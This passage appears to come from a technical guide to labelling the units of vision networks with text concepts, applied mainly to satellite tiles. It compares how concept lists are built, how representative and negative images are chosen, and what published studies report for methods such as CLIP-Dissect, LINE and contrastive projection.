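The accuracies for CLIP, GRAFT and FarSLIP are for whole tiles or segments, not for the labels of units. Meissen and colleagues, Benson and colleagues, and Canizales and colleagues ran experiments on satellite models, but none of these experiments establishes how often CLIP-Dissect or SemanticLens correctly labels units in a satellite model, or whether changing from CLIP to GeoRSCLIP would improve the labels.

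A simple calculation shows why a respectable classification accuracy may not be enough. Suppose 2% of the tiles in an archive of 10,000 show greenhouses. The image-text model flags 80% of these tiles, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with greenhouses | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Tiles without greenhouses | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
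| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged tiles, or about 25%, show greenhouses. Even if the model flagged every greenhouse tile, this share would rise only to 29%. To reach 80%, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.4%.

A channel that is active on exactly the 200 tiles with greenhouses has a correlation of 0.43 with the flags, even though "greenhouse" is the perfect label. If the 490 false positives fell at random, the low correlation would do little harm, because a wrong phrase would rarely correlate as well. But such errors tend to have a cause. The archive might contain 490 tiles with warehouse roofs, all of which the model mistakes for greenhouses, with no other false positives. A channel that is active on exactly these warehouse tiles would then correlate with the flags at 0.86, so "greenhouse" would fit the warehouse channel twice as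 well as it fits the greenhouse channel.

Nothing in the labelling output would look unusual. If the model handles "warehouse roof" no better, the procedure labels the warehouse channel "greenhouse" with a high score and may give the greenhouse channel some other phrase.

### A screening test with a few dozen tiles

The analyst can look for such confusions before she labels any unit. For each important concept, she collects 20 tiles that show it and 20 that show its most likely look-alikes. For greenhouses, the look-alikes would be warehouse roofs, solar farms and plastic sheeting on fields. She should find the tiles through OpenStreetMap, a land register or places she knows, not by searching with the image-text model, which would return only the examples it already recognises.

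She then uses each candidate model to compute every tile's similarity to "greenhouse", with the same prompt wording and colour conversion that she will use for labelling. The 20 positive and 20 negative tiles form 400 positive-negative pairs. If a model gives the greenhouse tile the higher similarity in 320 of them, its AUROC is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.94. Forty tiles are therefore enough to reject a model that performs at chance, but not to choose between two models that score 0.80 and 0.85.

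Twenty negatives are also too few to measure rare errors. If none of them exceeds the threshold, the true false-positive rate among look-alikes could still be as high as 14%. To find such errors, she sets the threshold so that 16 of the 20 greenhouse tiles pass, applies it to the whole archive, and looks at 20 random flagged tiles. If 5 of the 20 show greenhouses, between 11% and 47% of all flagged tiles probably do, and the other 15 are examples of what the model confuses with greenhouses.

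Together, the two steps use 60 tiles per concept. For 20 concepts, that is 1,200 tiles, or a little over three hours at ten seconds each, plus the time to find the examples. If every candidate model fails to recognise greenhouses but recognises "large bright roofs", she can use the broader phrase and report that her labels do not distinguish greenhouses from other large bright roofs.

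## Choosing the list of concepts

With any of the five labelling procedures, the analyst can report "large bright roofs" only if the phrase is on her list. She can take phrases from a dictionary, the class names of a data set, an expert classification or a language model, and each source omits different concepts.

### Where the phrases come from

Using a list of common English words requires no knowledge of the image domain. With 10,000 or 20,000 words, the list includes colours, materials and textures as well as objects. But most of these words cannot describe a satellite tile, and any of them may score highest by chance, as "fostering" and "bibliographic" did for channels of an ImageNet network. A list of single words also leaves out things that are easy to see from above, such as centre-pivot irrigation, in which a rotating arm waters a circular field.

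Class names are fewer and closer to the subject. However, they describe what a network was trained to output, and a hidden channel may respond to something simpler, such as a shadow or a straight edge. Data sets also use different names for similar things. *GeoSeg-OV* (2026) gives the example of "impervious surface", "developed space" and "urban", which overlap in meaning but come from different satellite and aerial collections. It keeps the three separate because it tests whether a segmentation model can handle each collection's vocabulary. An analyst who pooled the names would have three labels for much the same surface.

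Expert classifications, such as land-cover schemes, come with definitions and aim to cover everything on the map. Their terms often need rewording before an image-text model can use them. *LandSegmenter* (2025), which maps land cover from text prompts, changes "flooded vegetation" to "wetland" and "trees" to "tree; forest; wood". It replaces "Open spaces", which could equally mean parks, with "bare land; barren land; rock, sand, clay and soil". Medicine has similar resources, and the list of 763 concepts for mammograms drew on one of them.

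A language model can expand any of these lists. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) gives a language model a class name and the data set's documentation, and asks for up to 15 phrases. Its instructions for aerial images allow synonyms, surface descriptions such as "asphalt road" and words such as "roof" and "canopy", provided they fit the definition, but forbid new land-cover categories. That restriction suits a map with fixed classes. The analyst doesn't know what her channels respond to, so she should also ask for new concepts in a separate request.

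There is some evidence that extra wordings help. *Prompt-Calibrated SAM 3 for Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to propose phrases for each class, then filters them using knowledge about the class. The segmentation system reached an average intersection over union (IoU) of 56.1% on eight benchmarks, 3.9 percentage points above the best earlier method that needed no training. The system also combines the responses to the phrases in a new way, so the wordings account for only part of the gain. Song and colleagues warn that simply adding up the responses to many phrases carries noise into the result.

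### How a list fails

The most obvious failure is a missing word. If the list has no word for greenhouses, a channel that responds to them can be labelled "warehouse roofs". A word can also be too broad or too narrow. If the list contains only land-cover classes, a channel that responds to circular irrigated fields will probably get "cropland". If it contains "vineyard" but no general phrase for planted rows, a channel that responds to vineyards, orchards and tea plantations may get "vineyard". A test on held-out tiles can distinguish these errors. "Cropland" fits nearly all active tiles but also many inactive ones, so it has high recall and low precision. "Vineyard" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the active tiles that show orchards or tea plantations.

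Adding a near-synonym to the concept list in CLIP-Dissect does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the existing concepts, but it can make a label seem unstable. Suppose a tile has a probability of 0.6 for "harbour" and 0.4 for "water", and the analyst adds "port", which has the same similarity to the tile as "harbour". The probabilities become 0.375 for "harbour", 0.375 for "port" and 0.25 for "water". "Harbour" and "water" both lose 37.5% of their probability, so "harbour" is still 1.5 times as probable as "water". But if 100 resampled runs return "harbour" 52 times and "port" 48 times, the label seems unstable although its meaning never changed.

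Splitting a concept between synonyms matters more when each pixel can have only one word, as in most segmentation. Suppose a channel is active on exactly the 1,000 pixels that show greenhouses, and a segmentation model labels half of them "greenhouse" and half "glasshouse". Each word then has an IoU of 0.5. If "built-up area", from a separate list of broader terms, covers those 1,000 pixels and 800 others, its IoU is 1,000 / 1,800 = 0.56, so the channel is labelled "built-up area".

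Some words describe how people use land rather than how it looks. A school and an office block can have the same roof, and "nature reserve" is a legal status. "Rangeland" means land for grazing, but a satellite image shows only the grass. For this reason, *DINO Soars* (2026), a study of satellite segmentation, replaces "rangeland" with "grass" and "developed space" with "pavement" in one data set. The researchers also expected "low vegetation" to work badly in two other data sets, but it gave better results than the substitutes they tried, such as "grass" and "greenery".

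*Perturbation-Regularized Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Segmentation with Unified Multi-Domain Evaluation* (2026) cleaned such a list for training by removing redundant synonyms, merging labels that look the same from above, and keeping only categories with enough visual evidence, which left 35. One of its examples is a built-up region, which different data sets may label "building", "house", "residential area" or "developed space". Using one name per region avoids contradictions in training, but merging all such labels would lose distinctions needed for naming units, because one channel may respond to single roofs and another to the street pattern of a suburb.

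### Descriptions in place of a list

Renzulli and colleagues avoided these problems by not using a list. They gave MedGemma the chest radiographs that most strongly activated each SAE feature and asked it to summarise what the images had in common. The answer could be a disease, but it could also be something a list of diseases would miss, such as an image artefact, the patient's position or a medical device. MedGemma then judged each description in a test like SLQ, on a balanced set of activating and non-activating radiographs. Renzulli and colleagues thought a robust medical vocabulary would be too difficult to build, but they report no experiment with one, so their work doesn't show that free descriptions are better than a list.

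In this test, 21 different descriptions of SAE features were more than 70% accurate, compared with two for MedCLIP's raw dimensions. The best reached 82%. However, the SAE has 8,192 features and MedCLIP's vector has only 512 dimensions. About 30% of the SAE features never activate. If the researchers tested all of the remaining 5,700 or so, the success rates are nearly the same, at 0.37% for the active features and 0.39% for the raw dimensions. The SAE's rate could be higher, because the researchers removed duplicate descriptions and more than 21 features may have passed. The full distributions are better evidence for the SAE, since accurate descriptions were more frequent among its features than among raw dimensions or features with shuffled descriptions.

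Free descriptions also bring back the near-synonyms. One feature is called "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and another "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema", though both mean fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. Eight of the 21 descriptions mention pulmonary edema. To count or search concepts, someone would have to group these descriptions, which amounts to building the vocabulary after all.

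Long descriptions are also harder to test. The most accurate one combines fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin, and its score does not show which of the three activates the feature. MedGemma was given only strongly activating images when it wrote the descriptions, and contrastive examples might have made them more specific. It also evaluated its own descriptions, so misreading a radiograph could raise a description's score. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the results.

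### A list that grows for each unit

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, start with a list and let a language model extend it for each unit. They record the unit's activation on 50 photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A scoreboard then starts with the five class names that activate the unit most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, the language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new phrase t. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of it, and the target model processes them. The phrase's score is the unit's average activation:

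s(t) = (1/5) Σ a(xᵢ), for the five pictures x₁ to x₅ of phrase t.

After the last round, the language model summarises the top three phrases in a more general one, which is scored in the same way. The highest-scoring phrase becomes the label. For one channel, the starting list gave "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which activated the channel more strongly than either. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

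Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in each of six networks. Pictures of LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE's largest gain over the next-best method was 0.18, on DINOv3, a general vision model. The gain was at most 0.15 on the networks trained on ImageNet and at most 0.05 on those trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On average, the language model found a phrase better than any ImageNet class name for 25% of the units, so a good fixed list was enough for most units in these networks.

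The AUC favours LINE because LINE searches for phrases whose generated pictures activate the unit, and the same generator drew the test pictures. When LINE searched with a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The researchers also correlated the activations with an image-text model's similarities on real images. The average correlation over all six networks was 0.047 for LINE, 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect, which writes labels from descriptions of image crops.

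LINE's small lead over Describe-and-Dissect is doubtful, because a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on two of the six networks. On the other four, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE averages 0.056. LINE's advantage over fixed lists is therefore better supported than its advantage over another method that writes its own labels.

Whether this would work for satellite tiles depends on the generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that medical and satellite imaging may lack suitable generators. They prompt for "a realistic photo" of the concept with a camera angle and lighting, so the analyst would have to change the prompt to request a satellite image. Even then, the generator may not draw the concept as the sensor would record it, a weakness LINE shares with the tests that use generated images.

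She can check the generator without concept annotations by having it draw 50 tiles for each class that her network predicts, then running the network on them. If the network correctly classifies 90% of real cropland tiles but only 30% of the generated ones, the generated tiles differ from real ones in ways that affect its predictions, and the activations they produce would be a poor guide to labels. A good result would not prove that the generator can draw finer concepts, such as greenhouses.

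The results also depend on the starting list. LINE missed a feature related to graduation attire because none of the ImageNet labels on its scoreboard were related to it. For satellite tiles, the scoreboard should start with land-cover terms. The search also takes a lot of computation. Eleven new phrases with five pictures each make 55 pictures per channel, or 112,640 for a layer with 2,048 channels.

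A less resource-intensive option is to keep the language model and leave out the generator. The analyst gives the language model the best phrases for a channel, asks for alternatives, adds them to her list and scores them on archive tiles with an image-text model. The results for the new phrases, like those for the rest of the list, depend on whether the image-text model recognises them.

### Logical formulas from text-prompted masks

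CLIP-Dissect and LINE reduce a channel's response to one number per image. La Rosa and Gilpin also use the location of the response, and describe the response with a logical formula of up to three concepts. Their approach extends Network Dissection but doesn't need human-made masks.

The user first divides the concepts into lists, for example one for objects and one for parts. A text-prompted segmentation model, CAT-Seg in the main experiments, assigns every pixel of each probe image to one concept from each list, which produces a mask for every concept. The method then enlarges the channel's activation grid to the size of the masks, and a clustering algorithm divides the grid's values into five ranges. Each range gets its own formula, so the explanation can cover both weak and strong responses.

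The method then searches for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the pixels in the chosen range. It scores all single concepts, keeps the best five, and extends each of them with every other concept using AND, OR and AND NOT. It keeps the best five of the resulting formulas and repeats this step once. To save time, it calculates an optimistic estimate of each candidate's IoU and skips candidates whose estimate is too low for the top five.

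Here is an invented satellite example, in which a channel is active on 1,000 pixels:

| Formula | Pixels covered | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3,000 | 800 | 800 / 3,200 = 0.25 |
| water AND NOT river | 1,000 | 750 | 750 / 1,250 = 0.60 |
| (water AND NOT river) OR solar farm | 1,100 | 840 | 840 / 1,260 = 0.67 |

The last formula suggests that the channel responds to smooth, dark blue surfaces. The concept "water" alone would not have shown the exception for rivers or the response to solar panels.

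La Rosa and Gilpin first checked whether predicted masks can replace human ones. For 512 channels of a network trained on scene photographs, the average IoU in the highest activation range was 0.079 with predicted masks and 0.070 with human masks, but the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts in this range. Some differences were harmless, such as "cdplayer" and "videoplayer", while others were errors, such as when the segmentation model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

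### The bird experiment

The main test uses a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, for which the researchers had no suitable masks. Their list combines terms for species, colours, shapes, body parts and patterns with the concepts from ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with human masks. They took the bird terms from the data set's annotation scheme but did not use the annotations themselves. They compared their method with two alternatives. One probed the bird network with ADE20K's images and human masks. The other used bird photographs, with masks from a segmentation model limited to a fixed set of everyday concepts.

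They also recruited 100 raters and excluded three for answering too quickly. The raters scored, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many concepts in a formula appeared in the active image regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and helped tell the classes apart (relevance).

| Masks and probe images | IoU in the highest range | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
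| Text-prompted masks on birds | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |
| Human masks on everyday scenes | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed-vocabulary masks on birds | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |

The text-prompted masks have the highest overlap, but at 0.077 it is low. On average, the formulas covered 19% of the active pixels, and only 13% of the pixels they covered were active. The human masks were also for different images, which may explain part of the difference between 0.077 and 0.052.

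The advantage also depends on the segmentation model. With the same concept list, four other models scored between 0.042 and 0.068, and the lowest score was below the 0.052 from human masks placed on the wrong images. La Rosa and Gilpin refined the list for CAT-Seg, and they note that the other models might do better with lists refined for them.

The large difference in relevance is partly due to the lists, because terms for bird colours and species are relevant to recognising birds whether or not they describe the channel correctly. The fixed vocabulary scored highest on alignment, which is closer to label faithfulness. Its formulas always included "bird", a term raters would find hard to mark down when every picture shows a bird. La Rosa and Gilpin regard the ratings as a supplement to the measured overlap, since few people know enough about both logical formulas and the task.

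Probing with everyday scenes also produced the strangest labels, such as "pool table", which had an IoU of 0.328, more than four times the average for the text-prompted masks. The bird network had not been trained to recognise pool tables, so some feature of them, perhaps the green cloth, must have resembled what the channel detects in bird photographs. A high IoU therefore did not guarantee a meaningful label. Similarly, an analyst who probed a crop classifier with aerial photographs of cities might get "tennis court" for a channel that responds to green fields.

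The method is flexible because users can add missing concepts to the list. One channel in the scene network responded to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, so the search labelled the channel "trade name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms, the formula included them and the IoU rose. Users cannot change the label directly, and the search rejects an added concept if it overlaps less with the activation than the existing concepts do.

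Every pixel must be assigned a concept, so anything missing from the list ends up in another concept's mask. Adding a concept can therefore change the masks of all the others in the list, though La Rosa and Gilpin saw no major changes in their formulas. They include "background" and "other" to cover anything unlisted, but these work only if the segmentation model learned them in training. They also found that "bird's wing" gave better masks than "wing".

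The method needs more computing power than CLIP-Dissect. The segmentation model has to store a score for every concept at every pixel, which takes about 42 gigabytes for a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 10,000 concepts, at four bytes per score. Explaining the bird network took about eight days on a single workstation. A few hundred well-chosen concepts are therefore more practical than a dictionary.

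Birds are an easier case than satellite tiles because, although bird species are a specialised subject, the images are ordinary photographs, the kind segmentation models are trained on. For satellite tiles, the analyst needs to know whether the segmentation masks are accurate enough to support formulas that rely on them.

### Can text-prompted masks work on satellite tiles?

Models built for photographs tend to produce masks with distorted shapes on satellite images. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* that CLIP reduces an image to a coarse grid of patches, and that information about the whole image leaks into each patch's vector. They add a component that restores fine detail and subtract part of the whole-image vector. For radar images, which are especially hard to caption, they train an encoder on pairs of radar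 and optical images so that it can use the optical model's link to text.

*Enabling Training-Free Text-Based Remote Sensing Segmentation* (Sosa, Rukhovich and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing models without training either. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines regions without labelling them, CLIP labels each pixel, and each region gets the label that covers most of it. On eight sets of satellite, aerial and drone images, this method reached an average IoU of 41.3%, compared with 11.4% for CLIP alone and 58.2% for a fully supervised model. On iSAID, which has fine-grained object classes, it averaged only 21.9%.

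Accuracy also varies between concepts. In single-class tests, Sosa and colleagues reached IoUs of 26% to 59% for buildings and 12% to 36% for roads. These figures limit what a formula can score. If a channel were active on exactly the pixels that show roads, its IoU with the predicted road mask would equal that mask's IoU with the true roads, which was 16% on one of the road data sets. An incorrect concept could easily score higher. For buildings, where the best result was 59%, the correct label is more likely to score highest.

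Most of this evidence comes from very detailed images. OpenEarthMap has a resolution of 0.25 to 0.5 metres, LoveDA 0.3 metres, and Potsdam 5 centimetres. The results therefore provide little evidence about masks for roads or houses in Sentinel-2 tiles, where such objects may be smaller than a pixel.

Newer systems use SAM 3, which accepts text prompts directly. *SegEarth-OV3* (2025) explains that SAM 3 returns masks together with a presence score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. If none of the phrases reaches a chosen presence score, the tile can stay unlabelled. But the same paper finds that using only SAM 3's masks for individual objects produces false positives when the vocabulary is large and often misses areas without a definite shape. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) notes that predictions can also change with the wording of the text prompt,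 even after a system has refined the masks.

*Geospatial-Reasoning-Driven Vocabulary-Agnostic Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate vocabulary for each image, using written standards for classes that are easy to confuse. Naming units with a vocabulary that changes from tile to tile would make their scores hard to compare. The written standards are more useful for this purpose, because a person or model that later tests the labels can apply the same definitions.

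### Building, pruning and revising a list

The analyst should start with the land-cover scheme for her region and the classes that her network predicts. She then adds colours, textures and shapes, along with things that map-makers leave out, such as cloud, haze, shadow and the blank edge of a scene. She can then use a language model to generate visible features and alternative wordings for each term. Someone who knows the region should read the final list, which takes an hour or two for a few hundred phrases.

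She then prunes the list by asking of each phrase what it would look like in one of her tiles. For Sentinel-2, this might lead to the following changes:

| Candidate | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| glasshouse | means the same as "greenhouse" | treat both as wordings of one concept |
| rangeland | names a use | test it against "dry grassland" |
| primary school | looks like other large buildings | remove |
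| car | smaller than a pixel | replace with "car park" |
| house, residential area | differ in scale | put them in separate lists |

Averaging the text vectors of a concept's different wordings makes them support one label instead of competing with each other. Prompt templates are often combined the same way.

After mean-centring, she finds further duplicates in the table of similarities by correlating the columns of every pair of phrases across her archive. A computer can compare all 179,700 pairs from a list of 600 phrases in seconds. If "orchard" and "olive grove" have a correlation of 0.98, the image-text model barely distinguishes them on her tiles, and she should report them as one concept. The screening test with 40 tiles shows whether the model can separate important concepts that look alike.

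The explanation method also needs a way to report that no concept on the list fits. One option is the threshold from shuffled activations. Another is to add decoys that cannot describe the images, such as "kitchen" and "violin" for satellite tiles, and return "none fits" whenever a decoy scores highest. Adding the phrase "none fits" to the list would not help, because an image-text model would compare it with the picture like any other phrase.

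Decoys also help to estimate how many of the remaining labels are meaningless. Suppose 200 of 600 phrases are decoys, and 5% of the units get one. If units that match nothing were assigned phrases at random, a third of them would get a decoy, so about 15% of all units would match nothing. The 10% that didn't get a decoy would have plausible but meaningless labels. The true share is probably higher, since real satellite terms resemble the tiles more than decoys do and are therefore assigned more often.

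For masks, she can use SAM 3's presence score or add "background" and "other" to each list. Before relying on these two words, she should check that the segmentation model assigns them in tiles with unlisted objects.

To revise the list, she looks at the units with no label or a weak one, writes down what their active tiles seem to share, and adds the missing phrases. A higher score afterwards does not by itself show that the list has improved. If a procedure scores each phrase separately, adding phrases can never lower the best score on the same tiles, and even random phrases will sometimes raise it. She can compare the gain with the gain from adding the same number of new decoys instead.

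After each revision, the researcher should label all units again, including those whose labels seemed settled, and record which labels changed. She stops when a round changes only a few labels. All the revisions must use one set of regions. She then fixes the list, tests the labels on regions that were not used in the revisions, and publishes the list with the results so that readers can see which words were available.

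## Choosing the images that represent a unit

Even with a good list of concepts, the analyst has to choose which tiles represent her channel. CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens both use the images that activate a unit most strongly. This is the obvious choice, especially for a multimodal language model, which can take in only a limited number of images. However, these images usually share other features besides the concept the unit responds to.

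Satellite images that strongly activate the same feature can share a climate as well as a type of vegetation. Benson and colleagues chose three features of their AlphaEarth sparse autoencoder that fire mainly on woody vegetation and checked the climate of the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80% of the patches lay in a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% lay in subarctic or continental climates. Someone who saw only the second set could reasonably label the feature "conifers", "cold climate" or "northern forest". The climate match doesn't show which label is right, because random compact groups of forest patches of the same size agreed with climate and biome maps about as well as the features did.

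The images that activate a unit most strongly can also be outliers. Meissen and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature for hypochromasia, or weak tissue staining, which may fire most strongly on empty slides. That response is consistent with the concept, since empty slides have very little stain, but a label based on them would describe blank glass and leave out the tissue. In a satellite archive, a channel for bright roofs might similarly fire most on sun glint or thick cloud.

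### How many images, and how active

Meissen and colleagues tested these choices one at a time on three kinds of images, including satellite tiles. They trained an SAE with 512 features on DINOv3's summary vectors for BigEarthNet tiles. For each feature, GPT-4.1 compared active and inactive tiles, wrote a short label for the one concept that only the active tiles showed, and then judged the label in the SLQ test. They repeated this with 768 features of UNI2, a model for tissue images, on head and neck tumours, and with 512 features for computer-rendered faces.

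These are the average SLQ-F1 scores in per cent, where guessing gives 50%:

| Images shown to GPT-4.1 | Satellite | Tissue | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 active image | 63.4 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| 4 active images | 68.2 | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| 24 active images | 69.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Active and inactive images in two grids | 69.4 | 67.9 | 59.9 |
| Each image separate | 71.1 | 69.6 | 56.1 |
| Active images from the 10th percentile up | 70.8 | 68.8 | 59.3 |
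| From the 50th percentile up | 71.2 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| From the 90th percentile up | 67.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 |
| Only the most active images | 65.0 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

The percentiles cover only the images on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 1,000 tiles, "from the 50th percentile up" means a random draw from the 500 tiles with the highest activations. For a selection of 24 tiles, "only the most active" means the 24 with the highest activations, or the top 2.4%.

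More images helped in all three cases. On satellite tiles, going from one image to four added 4.8 points, while going from four to 24 added only 1.5. Using the extremes instead of drawing from the upper half lowered the score by 6.2 points, so the choice of tiles mattered more than having 24 of them instead of four.

Meissen and colleagues attribute the poor result for the most active images to outliers and to a lack of variety, which makes it harder to see what the images have in common. Selecting the most similar images among the most active ones did slightly worse still on satellite tiles, at 64.5%. On rendered faces, which include no empty slides or damaged tiles, the score rose with the percentile up to about the 80th.

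The test also favours images from a wide range of activations. It counts every tile with an activation above zero as active, so a label that fits only the strongest activations will miss many of the tiles it has to predict. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the detection score that SLQ adapts, presents this breadth as an advantage, because yes-or-no answers take little compute and a test can therefore cover many activation strengths. An analyst who only wants to know what drives a channel to its highest values would need a different test, and might then prefer images with activations closer to the maximum.

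Presenting the images separately worked best for satellite and tissue images, while grids worked best for faces. The paper's explanation is that the faces are aligned, so a grid makes it easy to compare the same spot across images, whereas satellite tiles have no common layout. Lost detail is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 256-pixel tile covers 64 patches whether it is alone or in a grid of 24.

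Differences of a point or less are too small to guide the choice. Meissen and colleagues put the smallest detectable difference for BigEarthNet at 0.5 points, but that figure accounts only for the random choice of test images over five runs. When they combined the best settings for their next experiment, the satellite score was 69.6%, lower than the 71.1% and 71.2% that two of those settings had reached separately. The 6-point loss from using extremes is much harder to explain as noise.

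GPT-4.1 judged its own labels, which may have raised some scores. The experiment also tested only written descriptions, so it doesn't show that CLIP-Dissect or SemanticLens would choose better phrases from a list if they sampled from the upper half of the active tiles, although the risk from outliers is the same. SemanticLens would be easy to test, since it only needs a different set of images to average.

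### What the unit does not respond to

A language model given only active tiles can only guess which of their common properties activates the unit. Inactive tiles, or *negatives*, can rule out some of these properties. For example, if the active and inactive tiles for the greenhouse channel all show flat farmland, farmland can't be what activates the channel.

Meissen and colleagues compared five kinds of negatives, again by SLQ-F1 in per cent:

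| Negatives | Satellite | Tissue | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| Random inactive images | 69.6 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours by SAE features | 61.7 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Nearest neighbours by DINOv3 or UNI2 vectors | 61.8 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 65.2 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

Random negatives helped in each case, though the gain on tissue was too small to be meaningful. The gain was larger for a smaller labelling model. On faces, Qwen3-VL's labels improved by 14 points, from 52.9% to 66.9%, while GPT-4.1's improved by 3.9 points. Surprisingly, nearest-neighbour negatives made the labels worse than using no negatives, although they were meant to be the most informative because they resemble the active images.

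A *counterfactual* is a version of an image in which only the concept has changed. To make one, the researchers move the image's vector z along the feature's direction v until the activation reaches a chosen target a*:

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) · v / ‖v‖².

Here a(z) is the projection of z onto v, plus a constant, so the step reaches the target exactly. The researchers then turn the resulting vector back into an image with a diffusion model they trained for this purpose. They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, and give both images to GPT-4.1.

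Counterfactual images work for eyeglasses because removing them leaves the rest of the face almost unchanged. If a tile shows only open water, however, the generator has to replace the water with something else. It could produce a forest, a field or a city, but each would also differ from the original in colour, texture and layout. GPT-4.1 might then describe the new forest rather than the missing water. Meissen and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals suit concepts that are local and can be added or removed. By that standard, a greenhouse is a better candidate than open water, because bare soil could plausibly replace it.

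Unlike the random negatives, the counterfactuals also replace the active images with generated ones. DINOv3's vectors for generated satellite tiles meant to reproduce real ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the vectors for the originals. Some of the 4.4 points lost on satellite tiles may therefore be due to image quality, and a better generator could recover them. The result is disappointing for a training run of three and a half days on four large graphics processors, and the analyst would need a generator for her own network's vectors.

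Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, had more success with generated pairs on birds and cars. They raised or lowered one SAE feature in selected patches of a photograph, used a decoder to redraw the image, and gave the results to GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer multimodal model. The model then predicted which of two new images activated the feature more. For DINOv3 features on one bird collection, adding the redrawn images to ordinary active and inactive ones raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%. In one example, the active images left it unclear whether the feature responded to pale tails or an in-flight pose, and the redrawn images made the tail whiter without changing the pose.

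But labels written with the redrawn images were no better than labels written with ordinary inactive images. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, labels written from active and inactive images scored 67.3%, and adding the redrawn images gave 67.1%. The redrawing was also unreliable. When the model processed the redrawn images, the activation of individual patch features moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The analyst should therefore run any generated tile through her network and discard it if the channel's activation has not changed as planned.

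### Projecting out what two images share

Negatives can also improve retrieval from a list. According to *CoSy* (2024), an early method called FALCON identified concepts in the images that activated the unit least and removed them from the top-scoring concepts. Bouanani and colleagues object that this can remove a partly correct concept and leave only worse ones. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, instead uses the negatives to change the vector that represents the unit.

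They start with the 30 most active images. For each, they search for a *contrastive example*, the image with the most similar CLIP vector among those that activate the unit less than average. Let p be the active image's vector and n the contrastive example's, both with length 1. The method replaces p with

v(γ) = p − γ (p · n) n,

where γ is the strength of the projection. At γ = 0, nothing changes. At γ = 1, the result is perpendicular to n, so everything the two vectors share is gone. The method sums these vectors over all pairs, giving more weight to more active images, and picks the phrase that best matches the sum.

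Suppose most of the greenhouse tiles also contain irrigation ponds. In a simplified version, p = 0.6c + 0.8f, where c is the direction for "greenhouse" and f, perpendicular to it, is the direction for "pond". The nearest inactive tile shows only a pond, so n = f and

v(γ) = 0.6c + 0.8(1 − γ)f.

Without projection, "pond" scores 0.8 and "greenhouse" scores 0.6. At half strength, "pond" drops to 0.4 while "greenhouse" stays at 0.6, and at full strength only "greenhouse" remains.

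The idea works fairly well on everyday photographs. Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of two ResNets and two SAEs, using the roughly 21,000 class names of a larger version of ImageNet as candidate labels. They scored the labels by DMA, the unit's relative response to generated pictures of its label. Averaged over the four networks, full projection reached about 40.9%, compared with 38.5% for CLIP-Dissect, 37.1% for Linear Explanations and 35.7% for SemanticLens. The improvement over SemanticLens comes from the projection, since DMA on ResNet-50 rose from 28.2% at γ = 0 to 31.2% at half strength and 34.4% at full strength.

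For one SAE feature, nearly all the most active images contain a spider in a web, and the other methods chose labels such as "spider". The contrastive examples contained insects and spiders but no webs, and projection changed the label to "spider web". The fifth most active image shows a web without a spider, which supports the new label.

This projection can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive examples were other animals in the same habitat. Full projection removed much of the feature's animal-related information, and the best match was then "elephant tree", a plant. Projection at half strength gave the label "African elephant".

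Bouanani and colleagues also used contrastive examples to write new candidate phrases. They gave a multimodal model, InternVL3, nine active images and their nine contrastive examples, and had it propose three phrases for what only the active images showed. With the contrastive examples, 529 of 600 phrases were distinct, compared with 390 without them. Relative to the original list, adding phrases written from active images alone raised DMA by 8% on average over all labelling methods, and adding phrases written with contrastive examples raised it by 10%. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding better-fitting phrases, whether or not contrastive examples were used to write them.

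The number of images affected SemanticLens and full projection differently from GPT-4.1. When the set grew from the 30 most active images to the 100 most active, SemanticLens lost 14% of its DMA on ResNet-50 and full projection lost 4%. This is compatible with the satellite result. The larger set included images that activate the unit less strongly, and DMA measures only whether pictures of the label activate the unit strongly. The satellite experiment drew more images from the same range, which added examples without lowering the typical activation.

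### Skin lesions

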